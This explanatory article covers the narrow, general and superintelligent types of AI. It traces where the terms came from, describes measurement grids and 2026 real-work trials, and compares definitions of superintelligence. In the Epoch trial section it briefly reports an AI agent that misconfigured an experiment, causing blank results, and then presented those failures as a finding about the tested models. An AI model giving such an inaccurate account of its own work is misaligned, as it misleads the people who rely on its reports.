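# Artificial superintelligence: its place among the types of AI and why it is expected to be the hardest to build

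## The three types of AI and where the names come from

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would be far more capable than people at virtually all mental tasks. It is the most capable of the three types in a common classification of AI. The other two are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be about as capable as a person across most mental tasks, and narrow AI (ANI), which performs well on one task or a limited set of tasks. ASI is widely expected to be the hardest of the three to build, though some writers argue that an AGI would do much of the building itself, which would make the step from AGI to ASI short.

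The usual example of narrow AI is a chess program. *Will computers ever become more*, from the University of Notre Dame, points out that DeepMind's AlphaZero can beat anyone at chess but cannot make coffee, pass a philosophy course or negotiate a salary. An example of AGI would be a single assistant that keeps a firm's accounts this month and learns to draft its contracts the next, with about as much reading and correction as a capable new employee would need. An ASI would outdo the best oncologist at oncology, the best diplomat at diplomacy, and the best people in nearly every other profession.

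The scheme sorts systems by what they can do, not how they work, so a program of hand-written rules and a network that learned from data belong to the same type if they have the same abilities. The scheme also combines two measures. Narrow and general AI differ in how many kinds of task they can do, while general AI and superintelligence differ mostly in how well they do them. AlphaZero is far better than people at a few board games but can do almost nothing else, so it is nowhere near being a superintelligence.

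### Where the terms come from

People wrote about machines smarter than humans long before they needed names for less capable kinds. In 1951 Alan Turing warned that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that people would then feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still turn it off. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the idea of superintelligence back at least to that warning and to the statistician I. J. Good.

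Good's term was "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It is usually dated to 1965, when *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* came out, but the idea is a little older. Good's note on the text, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, mentions talks in October 1962 and January 1963, a first draft in April 1963 and small changes in May 1964. Good (1965) guessed that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is the direction the field took, and that it would design its successors. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, in a line reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, but no one did.

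The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which METR, a group that evaluates AI models, dates to a nanotechnology conference in November of that year. Gubrud was worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an arms race. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could take a person's place in essentially any industrial or military job, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious.

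The words "or surpass" left the first definition of AGI without an upper limit, and the clear distinction between AGI and ASI came later. Gubrud thought that a machine that matched human intelligence would probably exceed human capability, because it would not get tired, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without first needing a twenty-year education.

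Gubrud's phrase did not catch on at the time, and the term spread from a second, independent coinage. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI". Goertzel knew this would annoy people because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing this title. He remembers the book appearing in 2005, whereas IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularized the term in 2007.

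"Narrow AI" came into use as the opposite of "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used in roughly the sense of AGI. According to Goertzel, Kurzweil contrasted "strong" with "narrow" rather than with its natural opposite, "weak". Goertzel and Pennachin found the pairing awkward, but they also disliked "weak", since Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, was not weak at chess. Goertzel also had doubts about his own term, AGI, because no real system is ever completely general, and each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. He later proposed a formal definition that separates an intelligence's generality (its breadth) from its degree (its height).

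The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its present meaning, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The definition is usually cited to Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, but it already appears in the version of the paper dated 10 December 1997 (Bostrom, 1997). That version leaves open what a superintelligence is made of, and allows for a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. By 1998 Bostrom had added that the definition also leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, both in *FAQ*, a message from that August (Bostrom, 1998), and in the revised paper. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word to a much wider public. In a review of the book, Brundage (2015) described a superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas.

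### How the three became a set

It is not clear who first put ANI, AGI and ASI side by side. The best-known early case is an essay on the future of AI that Tim Urban published on his blog, Wait But Why, in January 2015. Urban (2015) called them "calibers" of AI, a word that suits a ranking by ability. He also presented the scheme to business audiences. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, reported his example of the music service Pandora, which can suggest songs but will "look at you blankly" if you ask it for dating advice. In 2019 the business scholars Andreas Kaplan and Michael Haenlein used the same three terms in *Business Horizons* for stages in the evolution of AI.

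After that, the scheme spread to introductory material such as ISB Executive Education's *AI at a Glance*, which teaches it to managers. Glenn used it to divide up policy in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations. He wrote that governments had principles and national strategies for narrow AI but had given little attention to the conditions under which AGI should begin. Some versions were less precise. UBS's *The evolution of artificial intelligence* describes the three types as stages and compares ANI to an infant, which doesn't fit Deep Blue, a narrow system that was very good at chess. The comparison treats breadth and level of ability as a single scale, so that any narrow system must also be weak.

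TechTalks' *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)* (2022) complains that too many corporate and government presentations open with the three categories, and that this never helps. It argues that the categories don't identify any technology or area of research, and that they suggest that one progresses along a continuum from ANI to ASI. It likens measuring today's software against AGI to comparing horses with unicorns. A reader commented that AI researchers talk quite differently, and reported finding no paper among hundreds that used all three terms.

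The point about technologies is correct, but it counts against the scheme only if someone uses the scheme as a guide to research. The scheme describes degrees of ability, and people can reasonably ask how far a system has come and how far it has to go without knowing what method will get it there. The complaint about a continuum is more serious. The names don't show that the types must arrive in order or that work on one leads to the next, so anyone who believes either needs a separate argument.

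### Two schemes that people confuse with it

Many explainers, including IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence*, treat narrow AI as another name for weak AI and AGI as another name for strong AI. But "weak AI" and "strong AI" are older terms that come from the philosopher John Searle, and they concern a different subject, whether a machine has a mind.

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. It used "weak AI" for the claim that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because they let researchers test psychological theories precisely. Searle had no objection to weak AI, which for him was a view about research rather than a class of limited machines.

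Searle's argument against strong AI is the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook that matches symbols to other symbols purely by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. One reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room, and he would still not understand Chinese.

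Whether or not Searle's argument works, the room in it answers as well as a native speaker, and a ranking by ability depends only on the answers. A superintelligence with no mind is therefore consistent with Searle's view, and a conscious machine with very modest abilities is at least conceivable. Confusing the two schemes leads to mistakes in classification. *Superintelligence what is it really*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, classifies ChatGPT as ANI partly because it lacks understanding, which is Searle's test and doesn't belong in a ranking by ability. ICAEW's other reason, that ChatGPT performs one main task, does at least concern ability.

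The other source of confusion is a list of four functional types, which often appears on the same page as the three types. In IBM's version, a reactive machine, such as Deep Blue, has no memory and responds only to present data. A limited-memory system also uses past data, as self-driving cars and chatbots do. Theory-of-mind AI would understand the thoughts and emotions of others, and self-aware AI would understand its own inner states and have emotions and needs. IBM says the last two do not exist.

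These types describe what goes on inside a system, or what it can model, so they do not correspond to levels of ability. IBM matches them anyway, putting reactive and limited-memory systems under narrow AI, theory of mind under general AI, and self-awareness with superintelligence. The last pairing makes the large assumption that a machine far more able than people would have feelings and desires of its own. It might, but Bostrom's definition deliberately leaves the question open, and Gubrud's AGI did not need to be conscious either. Artificial feelings therefore do not belong in an estimate of how hard superintelligence is to build, unless there is reason to think the abilities depend on them.

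### How developers build and measure these systems

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. To train one, developers show it an example, measure how far its output is from the right one, and calculate which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. A language model begins by learning to predict the next piece of text in books, web pages and computer code, most of which people wrote. The standard method for calculating the adjustments is backpropagation. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, which has turned out to be very wrong.

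In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a score, called the reward, instead of being shown a model answer. The training procedure then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. AlphaZero learned this way by playing against itself, with wins and losses as the reward. The method can produce a system that outperforms human experts, since nobody has to demonstrate the winning move, but it depends on having a score that tracks what people want.

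A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, which lets researchers compare one system with another or with people. Somebody has to know the right answers, or at least be able to check whether an answer is right. Once the leading systems all score close to the maximum, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart.

Training takes computing power, or compute, which researchers count in basic arithmetic operations. The term can mean a machine's speed, in operations per second, or the total number of operations in a training run. Early estimates of the distance to human-level AI relied on speed. Bostrom multiplied about 10¹¹ neurons in the brain by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina and got 10¹⁴. Bostrom used these figures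 to estimate when the fastest supercomputers would match the brain, and expected it to happen between 2004 and 2024, depending on which figure was right and how quickly chips improved.

Hardware is only part of the story, because better algorithms get more out of the same machine. Effective compute takes account of both:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency here is measured relative to a starting year. If a laboratory uses ten times as much hardware as before, and its new methods need only a quarter of the operations to reach a given result, its effective compute has grown by a factor of 10 × 4 = 40. The efficiency figure is an estimate, and it is less certain than the hardware figure, which is a fairly straightforward count. A method that saves three-quarters of the work on one task may save much less on another.

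## Narrow and general AI, and where current systems fall

Chatbots don't fit well into any of the three types. In 2023 ChatGPT could summarize a contract, write a short program and explain photosynthesis, which is too wide a range for narrow AI, defined as doing one task or a limited set. But it also got sums wrong and made up facts, so it was too unreliable to do an accountant's job. The scheme has no category for a system that is broad but much less capable than people.

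### A grid in place of three boxes

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, separate the two measures that the three types combine: performance, judged against people, and generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. Their grid has two columns for generality and six rows for performance, starting with a Level 0 for things that are not AI, such as a calculator. The other five rows look like this, with examples from 2023:

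| Level | Compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
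| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None (this would be ASI) |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90 out of every 100 people in the comparison group. From Level 2 upward, that group is adults who have the skill being rated. To rate a system's written English, for example, one would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Level 2 is therefore a higher bar than "average person" suggests, since the average person cannot do most skilled work.

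A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks and "most" means 90 of them. A system at the 55th percentile on 95 tasks is at Level 2, while one at the 99th percentile on 80 tasks, but no better than an unskilled person on the other 20, is only at Level 1. Morris and colleagues do not say what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, because people also have gaps in their abilities. They leave out physical tasks but require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help.

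Deep Blue is in the narrow column because it only played chess, and at Level 4 because it played well enough to beat the world champion. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is also narrow, but it reaches Level 5 because it does this better than the world's top scientists. The 2023 version of ChatGPT is in the general column at Level 1. Morris and colleagues judged it competent at short essays and simple code but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. AlphaFold is therefore four levels above ChatGPT in performance but less general, so it makes little sense to ask which is more advanced.

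GPT-6 Astra is an example of a 2026 agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, instead of only answering messages. OpenAI describes Astra filling in online forms, updating customer records, drafting research summaries, analyzing scientific data, and building a website and then checking that its features work. Astra clearly belongs in the general column, but its row is harder to settle. "Somewhat better than an unskilled human" greatly understates much of what it does, especially in mathematics and cybersecurity, but Level 2 requires it to match the median skilled adult on most tasks. Trials on real work, described below, put the best agents of late 2026 near the line between the two levels.

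The grid is also too coarse, because it classes every system as either narrow or general. Deep Blue plays one game, AlphaZero plays three, and a voice assistant handles dozens of household requests, yet all of them count as narrow. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to classify such systems, this objection led Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to grade breadth as well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), their paper, proposes five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered and how varied they are. An agent at the fourth level can operate across most human cognitive domains.

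### Two attempts to measure generality

Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no test, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult, and they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology to spell out what that involves. The theory comes from more than a century of statistical work on which mental abilities correlate, and it has shaped most of the intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from it, specified tasks for each, and made each ability worth 10% of the total score. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100% and counts as an AGI.

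| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

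GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. The storage tasks are things people do without noticing, such as recalling the gist of a story some time later or sticking to a correction made last week. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of profile "jagged". A system with such uneven capabilities is far above people on some tasks and below them on others, so a single score describes it poorly.

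The total also depends on how the ability scores are combined, which is debatable. With equal weights and a plain average, strength in one ability makes up for the absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term storage would score 90%, though it could never learn a job. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system should be called generally intelligent if it cannot retain anything from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the average with a score that reflects how well balanced the abilities are. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero, because one of its ten scores is zero. That seems too harsh for a system that can do so much, but the plain average of 57% is generous if the other abilities depend on the missing one.

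No model newer than GPT-5 has an official score. In August 2026, the web page that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the measure still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the zero for memory applies to a system that is more than a year old.

Google DeepMind published a second approach in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also divides thinking into ten parts, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

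In their procedure, researchers first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions so that it cannot have seen the answers in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile with ten entries and no overall score, so a strong faculty cannot make up for a weak one. If a system falls below the human median on even one faculty, Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle with at least some real-world work.

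This comparison group is easier to beat than the one in the 2023 grid. A system could write better French than the median secondary-school graduate in most countries and still write it worse than most people who know the language.

So far, however, the published profiles are only of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, to build the missing tests. It is also hard to decide whether systems should be allowed to use tools during testing. A history test doesn't measure a system's memory if the system can search the internet, but banning searches means testing something different from the system people actually use.

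### Whether every existing system is narrow

Explainers often state that all existing AI is narrow. ICAEW, for example, classifies ChatGPT as ANI. Morris and colleagues instead classify ChatGPT as a whole as "Emerging AGI", and list language models as competent narrow AI only for a subset of tasks, such as short essays. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreports them as rating current systems as competent narrow AI and not as any level of AGI.

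If "narrow" means limited to a few tasks, the claim that current AI is narrow was already doubtful in 2023 and is plainly false of the agents of 2026. But people who make this claim often mean that no system yet does most mental work as well as a person. Two trials on real work provide evidence about that kind of performance.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects, mostly from professionals on Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the job, and the professional's work. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. The index excludes physical work, projects that require talking to someone, and work that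 takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking.

Human judges compare the agent's files with the professional's. A project counts as automated if the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. Judges agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. In October 2025 the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the time of the Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier, and about 21% each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

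The rise came from changes to the test setup as well as better models. For the 2026 update, the testers gave agents a desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other models. These changes make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved, but they are a fair way to find out what AI can do.

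A score of 41.3% is closer to human level than it sounds, because a typical professional would be expected to score about 50%, not 100%. Judges comparing two equally good freelancers would rate each one's work at least as good as the other's on half the projects or more, since ties count for both. Even 50% may be a little high for a typical professional, because the freelancers chose which of their past projects to sell. Fable 5.2 is somewhat below the professionals on this mix of work, but it had to attempt all 23 categories, while each professional worked in their own specialty.

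The Center for AI Safety found no tendency for agents to do worse on projects that take people longer. The agents it tested could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly. In a project that required images of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a malformed mass. Checking the work properly also takes skill with professional software, which the agents lack. An automated judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human judges passed it on 6.25%.

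Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran the second trial on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

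Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did analyze a data center as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

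The October average of 65% does not mean that 65% of the job is automated. As Hong and colleagues point out, the models may be meeting the easy requirements and missing the hard ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work from an employee. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. On the other hand, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that AI has mastered, its average will understate progress. The trial was also small and took place at one organization, whose staff do unusually demanding work.

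Together, the two trials place the best agents of late 2026 just short of Level 2 in the general column if they are compared with professionals. The agents exceed Level 2 on most short, well-specified tasks.

### Whether AGI already exists

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Noema* that the best language models were already AGIs. As Morris and colleagues summarize the argument, generality is the key property of AGI, and the models had it because they could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages, handle images as well as text, and learn a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that an AGI must also perform well, and that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet good enough.

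That reply was convincing in 2023 but is much less so now. According to the newsletter Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. A senior figure at OpenAI said at the model's launch that AGI was here.

Comparing the system with an individual person strengthens the case. Nobody is a competent architect, animator, data analyst and product designer. An adult picked at random would probably fail nearly all of the 240 freelance projects, while Fable 5.2 passed about two-fifths. Mazeika and colleagues say that their index represents an economy of different specialists, so a low score cannot show that a system is less general than a person.

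The case against calling current systems AGI draws on an argument by Morris and colleagues that a system is not an AGI at a given level if there are tasks that people can typically do and it cannot do adequately. Learning on the job is a good candidate. A new employee at Epoch would make mistakes in the first week, hear about them, and make fewer by the third month. GPT-5 scored zero on the kind of memory this requires, and agents that keep notes only partly get around the problem. The mistakes in Epoch's trial also seem to come more from poor judgment than from a lack of knowledge. A careful person with no special training might wonder why a fifth of the results were blank. Fable 5.1 also produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow.

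The two sides disagree about what counts as AGI, so both can accept all of this evidence. If AGI means doing most mental tasks about as well as an ordinary adult, and great breadth can make up for some missing abilities, there is a respectable case that it exists. If it means matching skilled adults at their own work, or having every basic ability that people have, it does not exist yet, though the gap with skilled adults is closing fast. The business professor Ethan Mollick has looked for a middle position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

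Uneven capabilities also affect the step from AGI to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and says current models are not general enough to qualify. But because they are already superhuman in many respects, it expects the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks. A system's abilities are unlikely to all reach human level at the same time. By the time the weakest do, the strongest will be far beyond any person's, so the system will already be partway to superintelligence.

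### Whether generality is the right target

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, think the dispute is about the wrong goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), they argue that human intelligence is not general either. Evolution made people good at what their survival required, such as walking and recognizing objects, and these abilities feel easy even though they are hard to program. People are poor at many other things without noticing. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that beat him are not especially difficult to write.

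Goldfeder and colleagues' other main argument is that a system with fixed resources has less for each task when it takes on more of them. Training on several tasks together can even make a system worse at some of them. The "no free lunch" theorem in mathematics also shows that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins, and Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a machine that also folded laundry would have done as well.

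One proposed replacement for AGI is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. SAI would be measured by how quickly it acquires a new skill, rather than by how many skills it already has.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to the claim that people are specialized. They argued that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

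That is true, but it matters only if "general" means "able to do everything". Breadth comes in degrees, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels assume. A person who can learn plumbing, medicine and chess is more general than Deep Blue, even if there are other things that person cannot learn. The theorem is also weaker than it seems, because it averages over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, while real jobs have a lot in common, such as language, arithmetic, and cause and effect. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on many tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and the recent gains on the Remote Labor Index came from broad models, not specialist ones.

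The definition of SAI also requires breadth. A system that learned only about proteins, however quickly, would not qualify, because SAI must be able to learn any task that people can do. It must also do each task better than people, which makes it a more demanding target than AGI. The proposal to measure the speed of learning is more useful than the case against generality. Testing a system on a fixed list of tasks shows what it can already do, but an employer also needs to know how long it will take to learn the next one.

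## What counts as superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence differ on whom a system must outperform, at how many tasks, and by how much. Describing it as far more capable than people at virtually all mental tasks leaves room for interpretation. "People" could mean average adults, the best specialist in each field, or thousands of specialists working together. "Far more capable" could mean that the system does the same work fifty times faster, or that it does work no person could do in any amount of time.

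Suppose a company has an AGI that does every mental task exactly as well as the median person. The company runs a million copies, each working 50 times faster than a person, so in one year they do 50 million years' worth of human thinking, or more if they run around the clock. But no copy ever has an idea that would be beyond an average person. Only some definitions would count these copies, taken together, as a superintelligence.

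### Bostrom's definitions and his three forms

In the 1990s, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is far ahead of "the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills among them. Bostrom added that companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". In 2009, in the online magazine Edge, Bostrom again described an intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains".

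Bostrom's 2014 book defines a superintelligence as any intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier definition made the comparison with the "best" humans, and this one omits that word. Bostrom may not have meant to lower the standard, but the new wording allows a lower one. A competent lawyer, for example, greatly outperforms most humans in law but is still far behind the best lawyers.

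The book also describes three forms of superintelligence, summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. The guide compares the three forms to the ways a better baker might outdo others, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

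The million copies qualify as a speed superintelligence. A single copy would too, because *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets the standard at what "a typical human mind can do". The copies can reasonably be called a collective superintelligence as well, at least for work that divides into parts, such as checking a million contracts. Extra copies help less when the work does not divide well. In the guide's example, a person working ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one.

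The copies are not a quality superintelligence. Bostrom explained why in the 1998 FAQ on superintelligence: no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human's. He reserved the term "strong superintelligence" for an intellect that is both faster and better than a human brain, though he admitted that the line between strong and weak superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

Readers of the guide disagreed in the comments about whether quantity can make up for quality. One pointed out that there may be a thousand times as many composers today as in Mozart's time, but there are not a thousand Mozarts. Another replied that in science, earlier generations had made the easy discoveries, so later scientists look less brilliant than they are. A million copies of one median mind are at a disadvantage compared with a random million people, because about 10,000 of the people would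 be in the top 1% at any given skill and none of the copies would.

Bostrom's answer to this is that each form could eventually build the others. In his terms, the three forms differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks they can do themselves, but have the same indirect reach. If he is right, the company's copies might one day develop a quality superintelligence. That doesn't make them one now, any more than humanity is already a superintelligence because it might build one.

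### Better than the best person

The top level for general systems in the grid by Morris and colleagues is ASI, which METR's *AGI*, a short briefing on definitions and impacts, describes as "outperforming 100% of skilled humans". The system is compared with individuals, and any margin is enough. If the best translator alive makes one mistake every 200 pages and a system makes one every 210, the system is at the top level for translation. To count as ASI, it would need to outperform every individual on most tasks. Judged by the quality of their work, the million copies are at Level 2 at best, three levels below ASI. They would beat every individual only on tasks where speed or volume decides the result.

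Other definitions require a clear margin over human performance. Suleyman's essay for Microsoft AI, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" for a similar target. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes it as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming and writing. This is close to Morris and colleagues' top level but slightly easier to reach, because a Nobel laureate need not be the best person in the field. The company's copies don't meet either standard.

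"Far beyond" is still vague. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the *AI 2027* scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, made it more exact. For them an ASI is "2x better at every cognitive task", relative to the best human professional, than that professional is relative to the median one. They explain the doubling in their definition of an earlier milestone, an AI that is superintelligent only at AI research. There it applies on a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. If *m* is the median professional's skill at a task, *b* the best professional's and *a* the system's, the same reading gives:

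log(*a*/*b*) = 2 × log(*b*/*m*), so *a*/*b* = (*b*/*m*)²

Suppose an hour of the best patent lawyer's work is worth 8 times as much as an hour of the median lawyer's. An hour of the system's work would then have to be worth 8² = 64 times as much as the best lawyer's, and 512 times as much as the median lawyer's.

The required lead is therefore very large in fields where experts differ a lot, and modest where they are all about equally good. The formula fails on tasks that have a perfect score, so "every cognitive task" can't be taken quite literally. For example, if the best proofreader catches every error on a page and the median one misses two, no system can do better than the best proofreader.

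Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe ASI as roughly their "superhuman AI researcher" extended to all mental tasks. That system must do research 30 times faster than the best human researcher, and the company must be able to run 30 copies for each of its human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. The million copies are fast enough, and numerous enough for a company with up to 33,000 researchers. But they have the skill of a median person, who is much worse at patent law than the median patent lawyer, so they fall far short of the definition.

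### Better than a whole field of experts

All of these definitions compare the system with individuals, which is awkward for software that a company can copy. In *From AGI to ASI*, Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead compare it with large groups of experts, and a single ASI can consist of millions of instances working in parallel. The group can draw on the entire human population, and the standard is the best result that people could achieve, whether through one brilliant person or a team of the ideal size. The ASI has to do better than this on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Their definition is informal, but it is inspired by the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of average performance across all computable tasks.

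One proposed contest shows how high the bar is. An ASI competes against tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many people as work in an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. The experts spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology, textbooks and other knowledge that existed in 2010. The ASI must reliably do better than they do and finish at least about ten times sooner, within a year.

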